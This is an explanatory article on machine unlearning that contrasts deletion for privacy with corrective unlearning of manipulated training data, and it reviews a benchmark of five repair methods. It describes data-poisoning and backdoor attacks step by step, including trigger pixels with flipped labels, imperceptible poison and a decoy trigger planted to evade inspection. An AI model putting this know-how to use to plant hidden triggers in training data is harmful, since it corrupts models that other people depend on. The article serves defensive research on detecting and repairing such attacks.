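# Corrective unlearning and how it differs from unlearning for privacy

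## What machine unlearning is and the deletion request it was built for

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen data, knowledge or behaviour no longer affects it. Cao and Yang, two computer scientists at Columbia University, coined the term in 2015 in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They wanted systems that could drop a piece of data together with everything computed from it. Most of the early research that followed focused on cases where a person asks a company to delete their data after the company has already trained a model on it.

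Researchers have since used the term "unlearning" for two other tasks. Corrective unlearning repairs a model trained on bad data when the developer has found only part of that data. Another line of work tries to remove dangerous knowledge from language models. Researchers in both areas adopted definitions and tests designed for deletion requests.

### Why deleting the file is not enough

A model consists of numbers called parameters, sometimes billions of them. Training adjusts them in small steps until the model's outputs fit the training examples. Each example slightly changes a great many parameters, and later examples change the same ones again, so no parameter belongs to any one example. Deleting a photograph from the training folder after training leaves the model unchanged. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, contrast this with a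 database, where each record has a location and an administrator can delete it there.

Cao and Yang called the chain of things computed from a piece of data its lineage. In their example, a member of their lab lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the television show *Jeopardy!*. Google Now, which recommended news based on a user's search history, then kept sending the owner items about the show, even after he deleted the search.

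The traces that data leaves in a trained system can expose people. Cao and Yang cite an attack on LibraryThing, a book-cataloguing website, in which researchers watched how recommendations changed and worked out six purchases per user, with 90% accuracy, for over a million users. In another case, an attacker who had a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin and some demographic facts about a patient could infer the patient's genetic markers with up to 75% accuracy, without needing the hospital's files.

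### What the law asks for

The right to erasure, often called the right to be forgotten, stands in Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. It lets people demand that an organisation delete their personal data, within limits. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) is the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, and according to the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) a person needs one of six grounds:

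- the organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose;
- the person has withdrawn consent, and no other legal basis remains;
- the person has successfully objected to the processing, or objects to direct marketing;
- the organisation processed the data unlawfully;
- another law requires the deletion;
- an online service collected the data from a minor on the basis of consent.

The organisation may still refuse on any of five grounds, including freedom of expression, legal claims, and research that the deletion would seriously impair.

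Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether any of this applies to a trained model. Unlearning researchers commonly read Article 17 as covering both the stored examples and the model trained on them. Bogen and colleagues, a group that includes computer scientists and lawyers, say that reading is still "very much up for debate". They also think it would be extreme to destroy a whole model, trained on the data of thousands of people or more, because one of them asked for deletion.

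Whether the GDPR applies to a model depends on whether the model contains personal data, since the regulation does not cover anonymous data. In December 2024, at the Irish authority's request, the EDPB (2024) adopted an opinion on when and how a model can count as anonymous. In July 2026 the Board followed with draft tests for anonymous data in general. *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hunton, lists them: no record singles out one individual, nobody can link a record to another one about the same person elsewhere, and nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference from the data. A model that recites a named person's details on request would presumably have trouble meeting the third test.

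The EDPB's newest text on training data, the draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), treats a model that memorises and reproduces training data as an additional risk to people's privacy and rights. The EDPB is taking comments on the draft until 30 October 2026. A legal commentary, the National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), reads the draft as conceding that nobody can really delete personal data from a trained model with today's techniques. It objects that the draft still gives credit for output filters, which stop the data from showing but leave it in the parameters. A search engine can at least remove a result for one person, who can then check that it has gone. If the commentary's reading is right, the regulator has begun to plan on the assumption that the tool unlearning researchers have spent a decade trying to build is not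 available.

### Retraining as the yardstick

Whatever the law turns out to require, researchers settled early on a standard for complete deletion. The forget set, *S*, contains the examples from the full training data, *D*, that the developer gives the unlearning method to forget. The retain set is the rest of *D*. If the developer discards the model and trains a new one from scratch on the retain set, the forgotten examples cannot have influenced the new model. This is the retraining standard, and privacy researchers judge methods that need less computation by how close they come to it.

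Retraining is slow, and deletion requests arrive at different times. Cao and Yang needed over a day to retrain Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, after removing one bad sample. Bogen and colleagues note that retraining today's largest models is often prohibitively expensive. A developer who handled requests in batches might still have to retrain many times.

Exact unlearning gives the same guarantee as retraining with less work. Suppose a spam filter works by counting words, and 40 of the 100 spam messages in its training data contain the word "prize". The filter then estimates the probability of "prize" in a spam message as 40/100. To forget one of those 40 messages, the developer subtracts one from each count. The estimate becomes 39/99, the same as a fresh count without the message would give. Cao and Yang generalised this method to learning algorithms that use the training data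 only through a small number of sums. The developer stores the sums, subtracts the forgotten example's contribution from each, and recomputes the model. On Zozzle this took 987 milliseconds, compared with a day and two hours for retraining.

Removing an example is harder with neural networks because they learn step by step. Each step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so removing one example can change every step after its first appearance. For such algorithms, Cao and Yang proposed resuming training without the example, starting from the parameters where it had ended. They could justify calling this complete removal only if the algorithm always ends at the same parameters, or if the old final parameters could themselves have been a random starting point.

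Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, changed the training procedure instead. In sharded training, the developer splits the data into non-overlapping shards and trains a separate model on each. The finished system combines the models' answers. When a deletion request arrives, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held the person's data. With twenty equal shards, one request takes about a twentieth of the computation of a full retraining, though requests scattered over all twenty shards require retraining every model. An expert report on the EDPB website describes a refinement in which the developer also cuts each shard into slices, so that less of the shard's training has to be repeated. But the developer has to choose this arrangement before training begins. Bogen and colleagues point out that nobody can convert an existing model such as Meta's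 Llama 3 405B to it afterwards.

Approximate unlearning adjusts the trained model's parameters, often with a little further training, aiming for a model close to the one retraining would have produced. This requires a standard for how close the two models must be.

### The (ε, δ) definition

One standard answer comes from Neel and colleagues in 2021. They drew on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the output of a computation. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, restate it as follows. Let *A* be the training algorithm, with its random choices, so that *A(D)* is the original model and *A(D∖S)* the retrained one. Let *U* be the unlearning algorithm, which receives the original model, the forget set and the full dataset. Then *U* is (ε, δ)-unlearning for *A* if, for every dataset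 *D*, every forget set *S* and every set *R* of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] + \delta$$

For any property a model might have, *R* is the set of all models with that property. The chance that unlearning produces a model in *R* must be nearly the same as the chance that retraining does. ε limits the ratio between the two chances, and δ is a small extra allowance. The definition compares chances because training is partly random. Two runs on the same data, with different starting parameters or a different order of examples, produce slightly different models, so there is no single retrained model to match.

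Suppose retraining produces a model with a certain property 20% of the time, and δ is zero. If ε = 0.1, the factor *e*<sup>ε</sup> is about 1.105, so unlearning must produce such a model between 18.1% and 22.1% of the time. If ε = 3, the factor is about 20, and any rate from 1% to 96% is allowed. That guarantee can still be proved, but it is very weak. If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions must be identical, as in exact unlearning.

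Checking the definition on a real model is hard because a developer would have to retrain many times to learn how retrained models are distributed, and unlearning is supposed to avoid that retraining. Cao and Yang had used a looser measure, the share of test inputs on which the unlearned system and a single retrained system give the same prediction. They specified that the prediction need not be right, so unlearning still succeeds if both systems make the same mistake.

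### Forgetting an example and still getting it right

Under the retraining standard, an unlearned model may still answer correctly about a deleted example if a model retrained without that example would also do so.

Triantafillou and colleagues explain why with Feldman's (2020) memorisation score. The score is the probability that a model gives a training example's label when the example was in its training data, minus the probability that it does so when the example was left out. A photograph of a cat, labelled "cat" and surrounded by thousands of others, might score 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.01 (the figures are illustrative). The model has learned about cats from the rest of the data, so forgetting this photograph changes almost nothing. If the photograph were labelled "chair" instead, a model trained on it might well learn to answer "chair" for it, while a model trained without it would almost never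 do so. The score would then be close to 1, and successful unlearning would change the model's answer.

Privacy unlearning removes only what the model would not have learned without the deleted examples, so a developer who pushes the model until it fails on all of them has removed too much. This limit can disappoint the person who requested the deletion. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model might still produce a deleted phone number from what it has learned about other numbers. Even after a perfect deletion, they add, a model could reveal a person's health by combining facts in the user's prompt with patterns from similar people's records. Triantafillou and colleagues would call the deletion of specific examples "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the removal of a whole pattern.

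### Membership inference

The usual privacy test is membership inference, an attack in which someone with access to a model tries to tell whether a particular example was in its training data. This works because models tend to fit their training examples better than new ones, and fit memorised examples best. A simple approach is to measure the model's error on the example and guess that it was in the training data if the error is unusually low. A more careful attacker trains comparison models, some with the example and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles.

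To test an unlearning method, a researcher mixes forgotten examples with similar ones that the model never trained on and has the attack try to tell them apart. If the attack does no better than it would against a retrained model, it has found no remaining trace of the forgotten examples, though a better attack might. A method that overshoots also fails the test, because unusually poor performance on the forgotten examples lets the attack identify them. The randomness of training complicates this test too, because an attacker cannot easily distinguish the effect of one example from the effect of shuffling the training data differently.

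Membership inference is a suitable test for deletion requests because the trace that a person's data leaves in the model is itself the harm. The request is just as valid if the data was accurate and even useful to the model.

### Polluted data in the 2015 paper

Cao and Yang gave three reasons for making systems forget: privacy, security and usability. The security concern is that an attacker who adds doctored samples to a malware detector's training data can make it miss malware, and the detector has to forget those samples before it works again. Usability involves removing noise and wrong entries from the data.

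Their experiments focus mostly on security. They tested four systems and used a privacy attack only on LensKit, a recommendation engine. They devised their own pollution attacks for the other three: Zozzle, a spam filter for social networks, and PJScan, which detects malicious PDF files. PJScan caught 81.5% of malicious files when its training data was clean, 69.3% when 21.8% of the training samples were polluted, and 46.2% when 28.2% were polluted. Unlearning the polluted samples restored the original rate. The pattern is clear, but the exact percentages deserve little weight because the PJScan dataset had 65 files, half of them used for training.

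Repairing damaged models has therefore been a goal of machine unlearning since the term was introduced. Cao and Yang assumed that a list of the bad samples was available. They called the search for those samples "orthogonal" to their own problem and left it to a vigilant operator who notices that the spam filter has got worse and investigates, or to a program that analyses each sample. They conceded that any polluted data left in the system may still mislead it. They measured a repair the same way as a deletion, by agreement with a system retrained without the listed samples. The corrective problem that researchers defined in 2024 covers cases where the list is incomplete.

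### Poisoning, backdoors and mislabelling

Data poisoning, which Cao and Yang call pollution, means deliberately adding or altering training data to make the resulting model misbehave. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, only a way to tamper with its training data. For example, an attacker could sign up as a crowd worker who labels emails, or send doctored messages to an address that a spam filter's operators keep to attract spam. In one attack that Cao and Yang cite, polluting just 1% of the training data of SpamBayes, a spam filter, made it flag a legitimate email as spam 90% of the time.

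A backdoor is a hidden rule, learned from poisoned data, that makes a model misbehave when a trigger appears in the input. Suppose an attacker adds a small yellow square to a few hundred training photographs of stop signs and labels them "speed limit". The model learns to answer "speed limit" whenever the square is there but still classifies ordinary stop signs correctly, so a developer who tests it on ordinary photographs sees nothing wrong.

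Mislabelling means giving a training example the wrong label, such as tagging a cat as a chair. An attacker may do it on purpose, and Cao and Yang report a case in which mislabelling 3% of the training data markedly weakened a spam detector. More often it is an accident, caused by a tired annotator, an ambiguous picture or a faulty script. A model can memorise scattered errors one at a time without much harm to its other answers. Errors that follow a pattern do more harm, because the model learns a wrong rule from them. For example, if one annotator labels every lynx as a cat, the model also gets other pictures of lynxes wrong.

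## The corrective unlearning problem as Goel and colleagues define it

Cao and Yang gave their method a complete list of the bad samples when they repaired polluted detectors. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) ask what a developer can do with an incomplete list. The developer in their scenario has already trained a model on data from web pages, outside annotators and users. While checking a random sample of that data by hand, the developer finds that somebody has tampered with part of it. The sample covers only some of the training data, so the rest very probably contains more bad examples. Training a new model is expensive, so the developer would like to use the examples already found to repair the existing one.

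Goel and colleagues let the adversary change anything in the training data. Someone who edits the web pages that a developer scrapes can change both a picture and its caption, while a dishonest annotator can change only labels. The developer does not know which kind of manipulation took place. Goel and colleagues expect a method that copes with so strong an adversary to cope with honest mistakes too. That is plausible, but they don't show it, and a model handles scattered errors differently from errors that follow a pattern. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) treats the regularity of the corruption as a separate dimension along which methods have to be tested.

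The setting excludes two easier cases. A developer who knows the type of manipulation can use a defence built for it, and one who can get corrected labels can edit the model directly. Goel and colleagues say that corrected data is often unavailable. Ruling out corrected labels seems stricter than necessary for photographs, since an inspector who notices a stop sign labelled "speed limit" usually knows the right label. The restriction makes more sense when a developer learns from a tip-off that a website is unreliable and discards everything from it unread.

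### The identified fraction

*D* is again the full training data. *M* is the set of manipulated examples in it, and the forget set *S* contains the ones the developer has found, so *S* ⊆ *M* ⊆ *D*. (Goel and colleagues write these as *S*<sub>f</sub>, *S*<sub>m</sub> and *S*<sub>tr</sub>, and call *S*<sub>f</sub> the deletion set.) The identified fraction is the number of manipulated examples found, divided by the number there are:

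$$\alpha = \frac{|S|}{|M|}$$

Privacy unlearning is the case where α = 1, because a deletion request lists everything the developer has to remove. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) calls this fraction γ, and *Redirection for Erasing Memory* calls it the discovery rate.

A corrective method receives the trained model *A(D)*, the training data *D* and the forget set *S*, the same inputs as a privacy method. It does not receive *M*, so the developer doesn't know α. If the developer has identified 400 bad images, they might be nearly all the bad images in *D* or only a small part of them.

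Suppose the attacker who added the yellow squares and "speed limit" labels poisoned 500 of 50,000 training images, and the developer has found 400 of them.

| | Symbol | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | *D* | 50,000 |
| Manipulated set | *M* | 500 |
| Forget set (found) | *S* | 400 |
| Manipulated but not found | *M∖S* | 100 |
| Retain set | *D∖S* | 49,600 |

Here α = 400/500 = 0.8. Removing the forget set cuts the poisoned share of the data from 1% to 100/49,600, or about 0.2%.

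The definition also assumes that *S* contains no clean examples. Goel and colleagues mention false alarms as a complication for later work.

### Measuring a repair

The affected domain is the set of inputs on which the model behaves badly because of the manipulated data. In the example, it is every image with a yellow square, including photographs not yet taken. If annotators had swapped labels between two classes, it would be all images from those two classes. Goel and colleagues note that the affected domain is harder to specify for some manipulations than for others.

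Let *X*<sub>M</sub> be the affected domain, *h* the repaired model, and *P* the distribution of inputs together with their true labels. Corrected accuracy and retain accuracy are then

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{corr}} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[h(x)=y \mid x\in X_M\right]$$

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{retain}} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[h(x)=y \mid x\notin X_M\right]$$

Corrected accuracy is the chance that the model gives the true label on an input from the affected domain, and retain accuracy is the same chance on all other inputs. In both formulas, *y* is the true label, even where the attacker changed the label in the training data.

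Ordinary test photographs hardly ever contain a yellow square, so researchers measure corrected accuracy by adding the square to every test image and keeping the true labels. Suppose the test set has 10,000 images spread evenly over ten classes, and the poisoned model classifies every image with the square as "speed limit". It correctly classifies only the 1,000 images that show speed limit signs, so its corrected accuracy is 10%. If it correctly classifies 9,200 of the same images without the square, its retain accuracy is 92%. A good repair would raise corrected accuracy to near 92% without changing retain accuracy. Goel and colleagues also test the model on the manipulated training images, because a model can classify new images correctly and still output a wrong label that it memorised.

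Goel and colleagues compare methods by the smallest α at which each reaches a target corrected accuracy, such as 0.9, without losing much retain accuracy. In the example, a method that succeeds at α = 0.1 needs 50 of the poisoned images, and one that succeeds only at α = 0.9 needs 450. Computing time matters too, since a repair that takes longer than retraining is much less useful.

Researchers can calculate all this because they planted the manipulation themselves. A developer who faces a real attack may not know the affected domain or the true labels. Goel and colleagues therefore choose a method's settings using a substitute that such a developer could compute. They average the model's accuracy on ordinary validation data with the share of the forget set on which its classification has changed. The substitute is crude because it counts any change as a success, even if the model switches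 from "speed limit" to "traffic light" on a poisoned stop sign, which is also wrong.

### Removal should improve the model

People who ask for deletion have usually supplied accurate data, so removing it tends to make a model somewhat worse, and privacy researchers try to keep that loss small. Manipulated data has already made the model worse, so removing its influence should raise accuracy on the affected domain. Goel and colleagues add that accuracy may also rise elsewhere, because wrong labels can distort the internal features the model uses for other inputs.

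This changes what a method should do with the forget set. Some privacy methods push the model towards random answers on the forgotten examples. That breaks the link between the yellow square and "speed limit", but the developer wants the model to answer "stop sign", and a random answer among ten classes is right only one time in ten.

Getting the model to predict the right label is difficult when nobody has supplied it. If a medical image can only show a tumour or no tumour, pushing the model away from the wrong label leaves only the right one. But if a stop sign is mislabelled "speed limit" in a dataset with ten classes, pushing the model away from that label leaves nine candidates, and nothing in the forget set indicates which is correct. The method has to infer the correct label from what the model learned about ordinary stop signs.

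### Retraining relearns the fault

Under the retraining standard, the developer in the example would train a new model from scratch on the remaining 49,600 images. A hundred of these, about 0.2%, still carry the yellow square and the wrong label, and even that small a share can do a lot of harm.

But ordinary photographs have no yellow square, so nothing in the retain set contradicts those hundred images. The deletion leaves fewer images that support the false rule, but every remaining training image with a square still has the label "speed limit". When Goel and colleagues tried an attack of this size, retraining did poorly even with 80% of the poisoned images found.

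This retrained model is perfect by the standard of privacy unlearning. It satisfies the (ε, δ) definition with both parameters at zero, and no membership inference attack will find a trace of the 400 deleted images in it. But it still outputs "speed limit" when an image contains the square. Any method that aims to imitate retraining has the same problem. In the sharded training of Bourtoule and colleagues, for example, the developer would retrain each shard that held a known poisoned image, but the training data would still include the other hundred.

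A better standard of comparison would be a model trained on *D∖M*, or on the same images with their labels corrected. The developer can't build either one without knowing *M*, but researchers can in an experiment. *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories* (Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) uses a model trained on fully corrected data as its reference. The work is on graph neural networks, which learn from linked data such as social networks. With only 5% of the bad data identified, its method did better than retraining. Under the privacy definition, no method could beat retraining, because any departure from the retrained model's behaviour counts as a failure to forget.

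### Nothing has to stay secret

Privacy unlearning fails if an outsider can tell that a deleted example was once in the training data. Corrective unlearning does not need to hide this, because revealing that a poisoned image of a stop sign was in the training data does no harm, and the attacker already knows it was there. Corrective unlearning therefore needs neither an (ε, δ) guarantee nor a membership inference test.

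Dropping these requirements removes a serious obstacle to testing. In a 2023 paper, Goel and several of the same co-authors argued that rigorously testing for indistinguishability from retraining is computationally infeasible in deep learning. The tester must retrain many times and may also have to search for a matching training procedure, since some versions of the definition allow the comparison models to be trained differently from the original. By contrast, measuring accuracy on the affected domain requires only one model and a set of test images.

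The developer may also keep the bad examples to train a detector or test the repaired model, and can return them to the training set if somebody relabels them. But if the bad data is also personal data, such as poisoned photographs of real people, one of those people may still ask for deletion. The developer then has to meet the standards for both corrective unlearning and privacy unlearning.

### A statistical problem as well as a computational one

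If retraining took no time or compute, privacy unlearning would be easy, because the developer could retrain after every deletion request. Retraining would help much less if the developer had identified only 400 of the 500 poisoned images. The other 100 would still be in the retain set, so every model trained on it would have the same backdoor.

Goel and colleagues describe this as adding a statistical dimension to a computational problem. The developer must use a sample, *S*, to draw conclusions about all the manipulated data, *M*, and the inputs the model will get wrong. A sample usually fits more than one conclusion. The 400 images all have a yellow square, but they may also come from one website and mostly show signs at night. A method that treats darkness as the mark of manipulation will make the model worse on ordinary night photographs and may leave the backdoor in place. Finding more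 manipulated images would help to distinguish between the explanations, as would night photographs known to be clean.

*Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (2026), a theoretical paper, makes a similar distinction for the removal of a whole unwanted category of data. Removing all of it takes too much computation, while removing a random part is statistically inefficient, so the paper analyses which part to remove. Its guarantees assume that somebody has already sorted the samples into unwanted and desired ones, whereas in corrective unlearning that sorting is incomplete from the start. The paper acknowledges that finding all the unwanted samples may itself be hard.

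If retraining took no compute, the developer could use it to search for the missing hundred images by leaving out one batch after another and checking whether the yellow square still worked. A reader may reasonably ask why the developer doesn't do this.

### Using the found examples to detect the rest

The developer could train a detector on the 400 identified poisoned images, run it over the remaining 49,600 images, delete whatever it flags and retrain. If the detector worked, α would rise to nearly 1 and the privacy methods would suffice for corrective unlearning.

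Goel and colleagues reply with lower bounds from learning theory, which limit how well any method can learn from a given number of examples. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, one for each pixel in each of three colours. They argue that 500 examples are too few to guarantee an accurate detector in that many dimensions.

Mohri, in *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets*, a set of university lecture slides, gives a standard bound of this kind. It depends on the VC dimension, *d*, which measures how flexible a family of rules is. The VC dimension is the largest number of points for which the family can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. A linear rule multiplies each number in the image by a weight, adds up the results and flags the image if the total passes a threshold. In *n* dimensions, linear rules have a VC dimension of *n* + 1, so here *d* =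 3,073. For any learning method that receives *m* labelled examples, there is some distribution of inputs, and some correct rule in the family, for which

$$\Pr\left[\text{error} > \frac{d-1}{32m}\right] \ge \frac{1}{100}$$

With *m* = 500, the fraction is 3,072/16,000 = 0.192. So in the worst case, the detector has at least a 1% chance of being wrong on more than 19% of images.

A rougher argument shows where such bounds come from. Suppose linear rules can label a set of 3,073 images in every possible combination, all the images are equally likely, and a coin toss decides whether each one counts as manipulated. Five hundred examples reveal at most 500 of the tosses. Because the rules allow every combination, those examples give no information about the other 2,573 images, so the detector will get half of them wrong on average, for an expected error of about 42%.

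The theorem guarantees that a bad distribution exists, but the yellow-square dataset isn't one, so it's unclear how much the theorem proves about a real poisoned dataset. Suppose the developer has inspected 5,000 images and trains the detector on all of them, including the clean ones. The bound falls to 3,072/160,000, or 1.9%. A useless detector that never flags anything already does better than this worst case, because it is wrong only on the poisoned images, which are 1% of the total.

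Real manipulations may also follow simple rules. In their poisoning test, Goel and colleagues turned 0.3% of an image's pixels white, or about three pixels in a 32-by-32 image. A developer who knew that the trigger was some set of three white pixels would have about 178 million possible sets to consider. A family of that size has a VC dimension of at most 27, so a few dozen poisoned images would probably be enough to find the right set. The reply therefore depends mostly on the assumption that the developer doesn't know what kind of manipulation to look for.

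The bound also gives false alarms and misses equal weight, though the developer has no reason to. Throwing out 2,000 clean images along with the poisoned ones would do the model little harm, while missing a hundred poisoned ones can leave the backdoor in place. A detector with a mediocre error rate could still be good enough if nearly all its errors were false alarms.

Reading the reply as a proof that detection is hopeless raises a further difficulty. Suppose a corrective method works so well that the repaired model gives the true label even on the manipulated training images. The developer can then list every training image whose recorded label differs from the model's. That list will contain the mislabelled images, along with some clean ones that the model gets wrong. So where the manipulation changed labels, a complete repair would give the developer a way to detect the bad images, and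 a proof that nobody can detect them would also rule out such a repair.

The reply shows only that a developer who knows nothing about the manipulation has no general guarantee that a few hundred examples will lead to the rest. The search may still succeed for any particular attack, and Goel and colleagues list procedures for inferring more manipulated samples as an open question. Two of them later co-wrote *Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), which searches for the remaining poison starting from one input on which the model misbehaves.

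### Whether the found examples are a fair sample

The discussion so far has assumed, as Goel and colleagues do explicitly, that the manipulated examples developers find resemble the ones they miss. Goel and colleagues describe the forget set as a small representative subset, which developers can collect by carefully inspecting a uniform random sample of the training data. If the inspectors recognise every manipulated example they see, each manipulated example in the training data has the same chance of ending up in *S*, and the assumption holds on average.

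Random inspection is laborious, though, because α will be about equal to the share of the data inspected. To find 400 of the 500 poisoned images, inspectors would have to check about 40,000 of the 50,000. Checking 5,000 would find about 50, giving an α of 0.1, the smallest value that Goel and colleagues test. With a billion training images, checking 10,000 gives an α of 0.00001. Developers who rely on random inspection at that scale need methods that work at a far lower α than any in the 2024 experiments.

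A representative sample lets the developer estimate how much bad data remains. If a tenth of the data contains 50 poisoned images, the full dataset probably contains about 500.

Now suppose the adversary uses two triggers. Half of the 500 poisoned images carry the yellow square, and the other half carry a faint pattern that no inspector can see. The inspectors check half the training data and find about 125 poisoned images, all with squares. Overall α is about 125/500 = 0.25, but it is about 0.5 for the squares and zero for the pattern. A method that generalises from the forget set might remove the squares' influence completely, but it would have no information about the pattern.

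The developer would have little chance of noticing. Finding 125 bad images in half the data suggests a total of 250, so the developer would believe that half of them had already been found. The substitute score for choosing settings would also look good, because it combines accuracy on ordinary images with changes on the forget set, and neither set of images contains the faint pattern. An adversary who knows how the developer inspects data could even plant the squares as a decoy, hoping the developer would find them, repair the model and stop looking. Goel and colleagues say that an ideal method should withstand attackers who know how it works, but they did not test against such attackers.

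The same thing can happen by accident. Inspectors will notice a lynx labelled "cat" more readily than a mix-up between two similar species of beetle, so the forget set will contain a larger share of the mislabelled lynxes than of the mislabelled beetles.

Besides random inspection, Goel and colleagues mention that the developer might discover the problem through monitoring tools, poisoning defences or tip-offs, none of which gives a uniform sample. A defence finds the attacks that its makers anticipated, and a tip-off about one website exposes only the bad data from that website.

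In practice, Li and colleagues expect the first warning to be a visible failure, either in deployment, such as a misread stop sign, or in a test meant to provoke one. They doubt that developers can count on having a forget set. In an attack called Witches' Brew, the adversary adds an imperceptible pattern to training images but leaves their labels correct, and Li and colleagues think it may be impossible to find even one of these images. If so, someone who inspected all 50,000 images would still have an empty forget set and an α of zero.

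A single number such as α cannot capture these differences. Of two forget sets with α = 0.25, one may contain a quarter of every kind of manipulation, while the other contains half of one kind and none of another. A method that succeeds with one set can fail with the other. Goel and colleagues leave open how large a representative set must be for a repair to be possible, and what other conditions it must meet.

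## How existing unlearning methods fared when part of the bad data was missed

Goel and colleagues tested five existing unlearning methods rather than proposing their own. They planted bad data in three image datasets and gave each method only part of that bad data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. CIFAR-100 is the same size but has a hundred classes. PCam consists of microscope images of lymph node tissue, and the model has to decide whether each image shows metastatic cancer.

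The poisoning test used BadNet, a simple and well-known backdoor attack. The attack turned a few pixels white in the bottom right corner of some training images and relabelled them all as class zero, which is "airplane" in CIFAR-10. A model trained on this data classifies almost any picture with the white pixels as an airplane.

The other test, Interclass Confusion, changes only labels. The experimenters picked two classes and swapped the labels on half the images from each. They used cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 and maples and oaks in CIFAR-100.

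In the main experiments, manipulated images made up 1% of the training data (500 images), except for Interclass Confusion on CIFAR-10, which needed 10% (5,000 images of cats and dogs) for a clear effect. Further runs used smaller and larger attacks, down to 0.2% of the data. The identified fraction α ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, and each result is an average over three random seeds.

### The five methods

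The first method is retraining from scratch on the retain set. Fine-tuning continues training the damaged model as usual on the same data. It ran for 1,000 steps, compared with 4,000 for the original CIFAR-10 training. It relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what further training no longer reinforces.

The "bad teacher" method uses distillation, training one model to reproduce another's output probabilities. The teacher is a network with random parameters. The damaged model learns to copy this teacher on the forget set, so its answers there become random, and to copy its own earlier answers on the retain set.

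Scrub alternates between pushing the model away from its original answers on the forget set and pulling it towards its original answers and the recorded labels on the retain set. It pushes only during the first 200 of 1,000 steps.

When the forget set is incomplete, Scrub and the bad teacher train the model to keep giving the wrong labels for the poisoned images that were missed. Those images are in the retain set, where both methods train the model to match the damaged model's original outputs.

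Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup introduced in 2023, involves no further training. For each parameter θ<sub>i</sub>, it measures how strongly the model's loss (the error that training reduces) reacts to a small change in that parameter. It takes this measurement on the forget set, giving *F*<sub>i</sub>, and on the retain set, giving *R*<sub>i</sub>. The importance ratio is *r*<sub>i</sub> = *F*<sub>i</sub>/*R*<sub>i</sub>. If the ratio is above a chosen threshold, SSD shrinks the parameter:

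$$\theta_i \leftarrow \min\left(\frac{\lambda}{r_i},\, 1\right)\theta_i$$

The developer chooses both λ and the threshold. If both are 100, a parameter with a ratio of 800 shrinks to an eighth of its value, and one with a ratio of 50 does not change.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Retraining brought no improvement against poisoning until the developer had found about 80% of the poisoned images. When 500 were planted, the hundred or so that were missed were enough to keep the backdoor working. Fine-tuning and Scrub also did poorly, though Scrub did better than fine-tuning. When all the poisoned images had been found (α = 1) and none remained in the retain set, retraining gave the highest corrected accuracy, as expected.

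SSD restored corrected accuracy when only 50 of the poisoned images, or 10%, had been identified. This is the benchmark's most important positive result because it shows that repairing a model does not always require finding most of the bad data. The repaired model also predicted the true labels of the poisoned training images, so a developer could use it to relabel them.

On Interclass Confusion, SSD never improved on the damaged model. Retraining got steadily better as α rose, and fine-tuning did better than Scrub. The bad teacher method did badly in both tests because random answers are usually wrong.

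The label counts help explain why retraining improves gradually in one test and hardly at all in the other. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of cats. After the swap, 2,500 are labelled "cat" and 2,500 "dog", so the labels contain no information about which is which. If the developer finds and removes half of the mislabelled cats, 2,500 correct labels and 1,250 wrong ones remain. At α = 0.8, only 500 wrong ones remain. Each removal increases the share of correct labels. In the backdoor test, no clean image contains the white pixels, so there are no correctly labelled examples to counteract the poisoned ones that remain.

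The unlearning methods also affected the model's other answers differently. The table shows each method's change in retain accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the ten values of α, and its average running time on one graphics card.

| Method | Poisoning, CIFAR-10 | Poisoning, CIFAR-100 | Confusion, CIFAR-10 | Confusion, CIFAR-100 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | +0.75 | +0.23 | +0.44 | −0.01 | 49.9 |
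| Fine-tuning | +0.97 | +0.40 | +0.79 | +0.31 | 10.5 |
| Bad teacher | +0.29 | +0.02 | +0.23 | −0.04 | 33.2 |
| Scrub | +0.69 | +0.09 | −3.27 | −0.06 | 16.9 |
| SSD | −8.94 | −3.25 | −1.63 | −5.43 | 1.8 |

SSD is by far the fastest method and also the most damaging. The poisoned CIFAR-10 model started with a retain accuracy of 90.5%, so a loss of 8.94 points roughly doubles its error rate on ordinary pictures. Few developers would accept that to close a backdoor if they had any alternative. The approach can be made less damaging, though. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) describes a later variant that cut SSD's average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41% in the paper's own tests.

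### Why SSD removed the backdoor but not the confusion

Goel and colleagues suspected that a backdoor depends on a few parameters, while confusion between two classes depends on many. To check, they plotted the importance ratio of every parameter in both cases. A few parameters in the poisoned model had extreme ratios, some around 800, while no ratio in the confused model reached 200. SSD can remove a backdoor by shrinking the few outliers. The confused model has no small group of parameters to shrink, and shrinking many of them damages everything else the model does.

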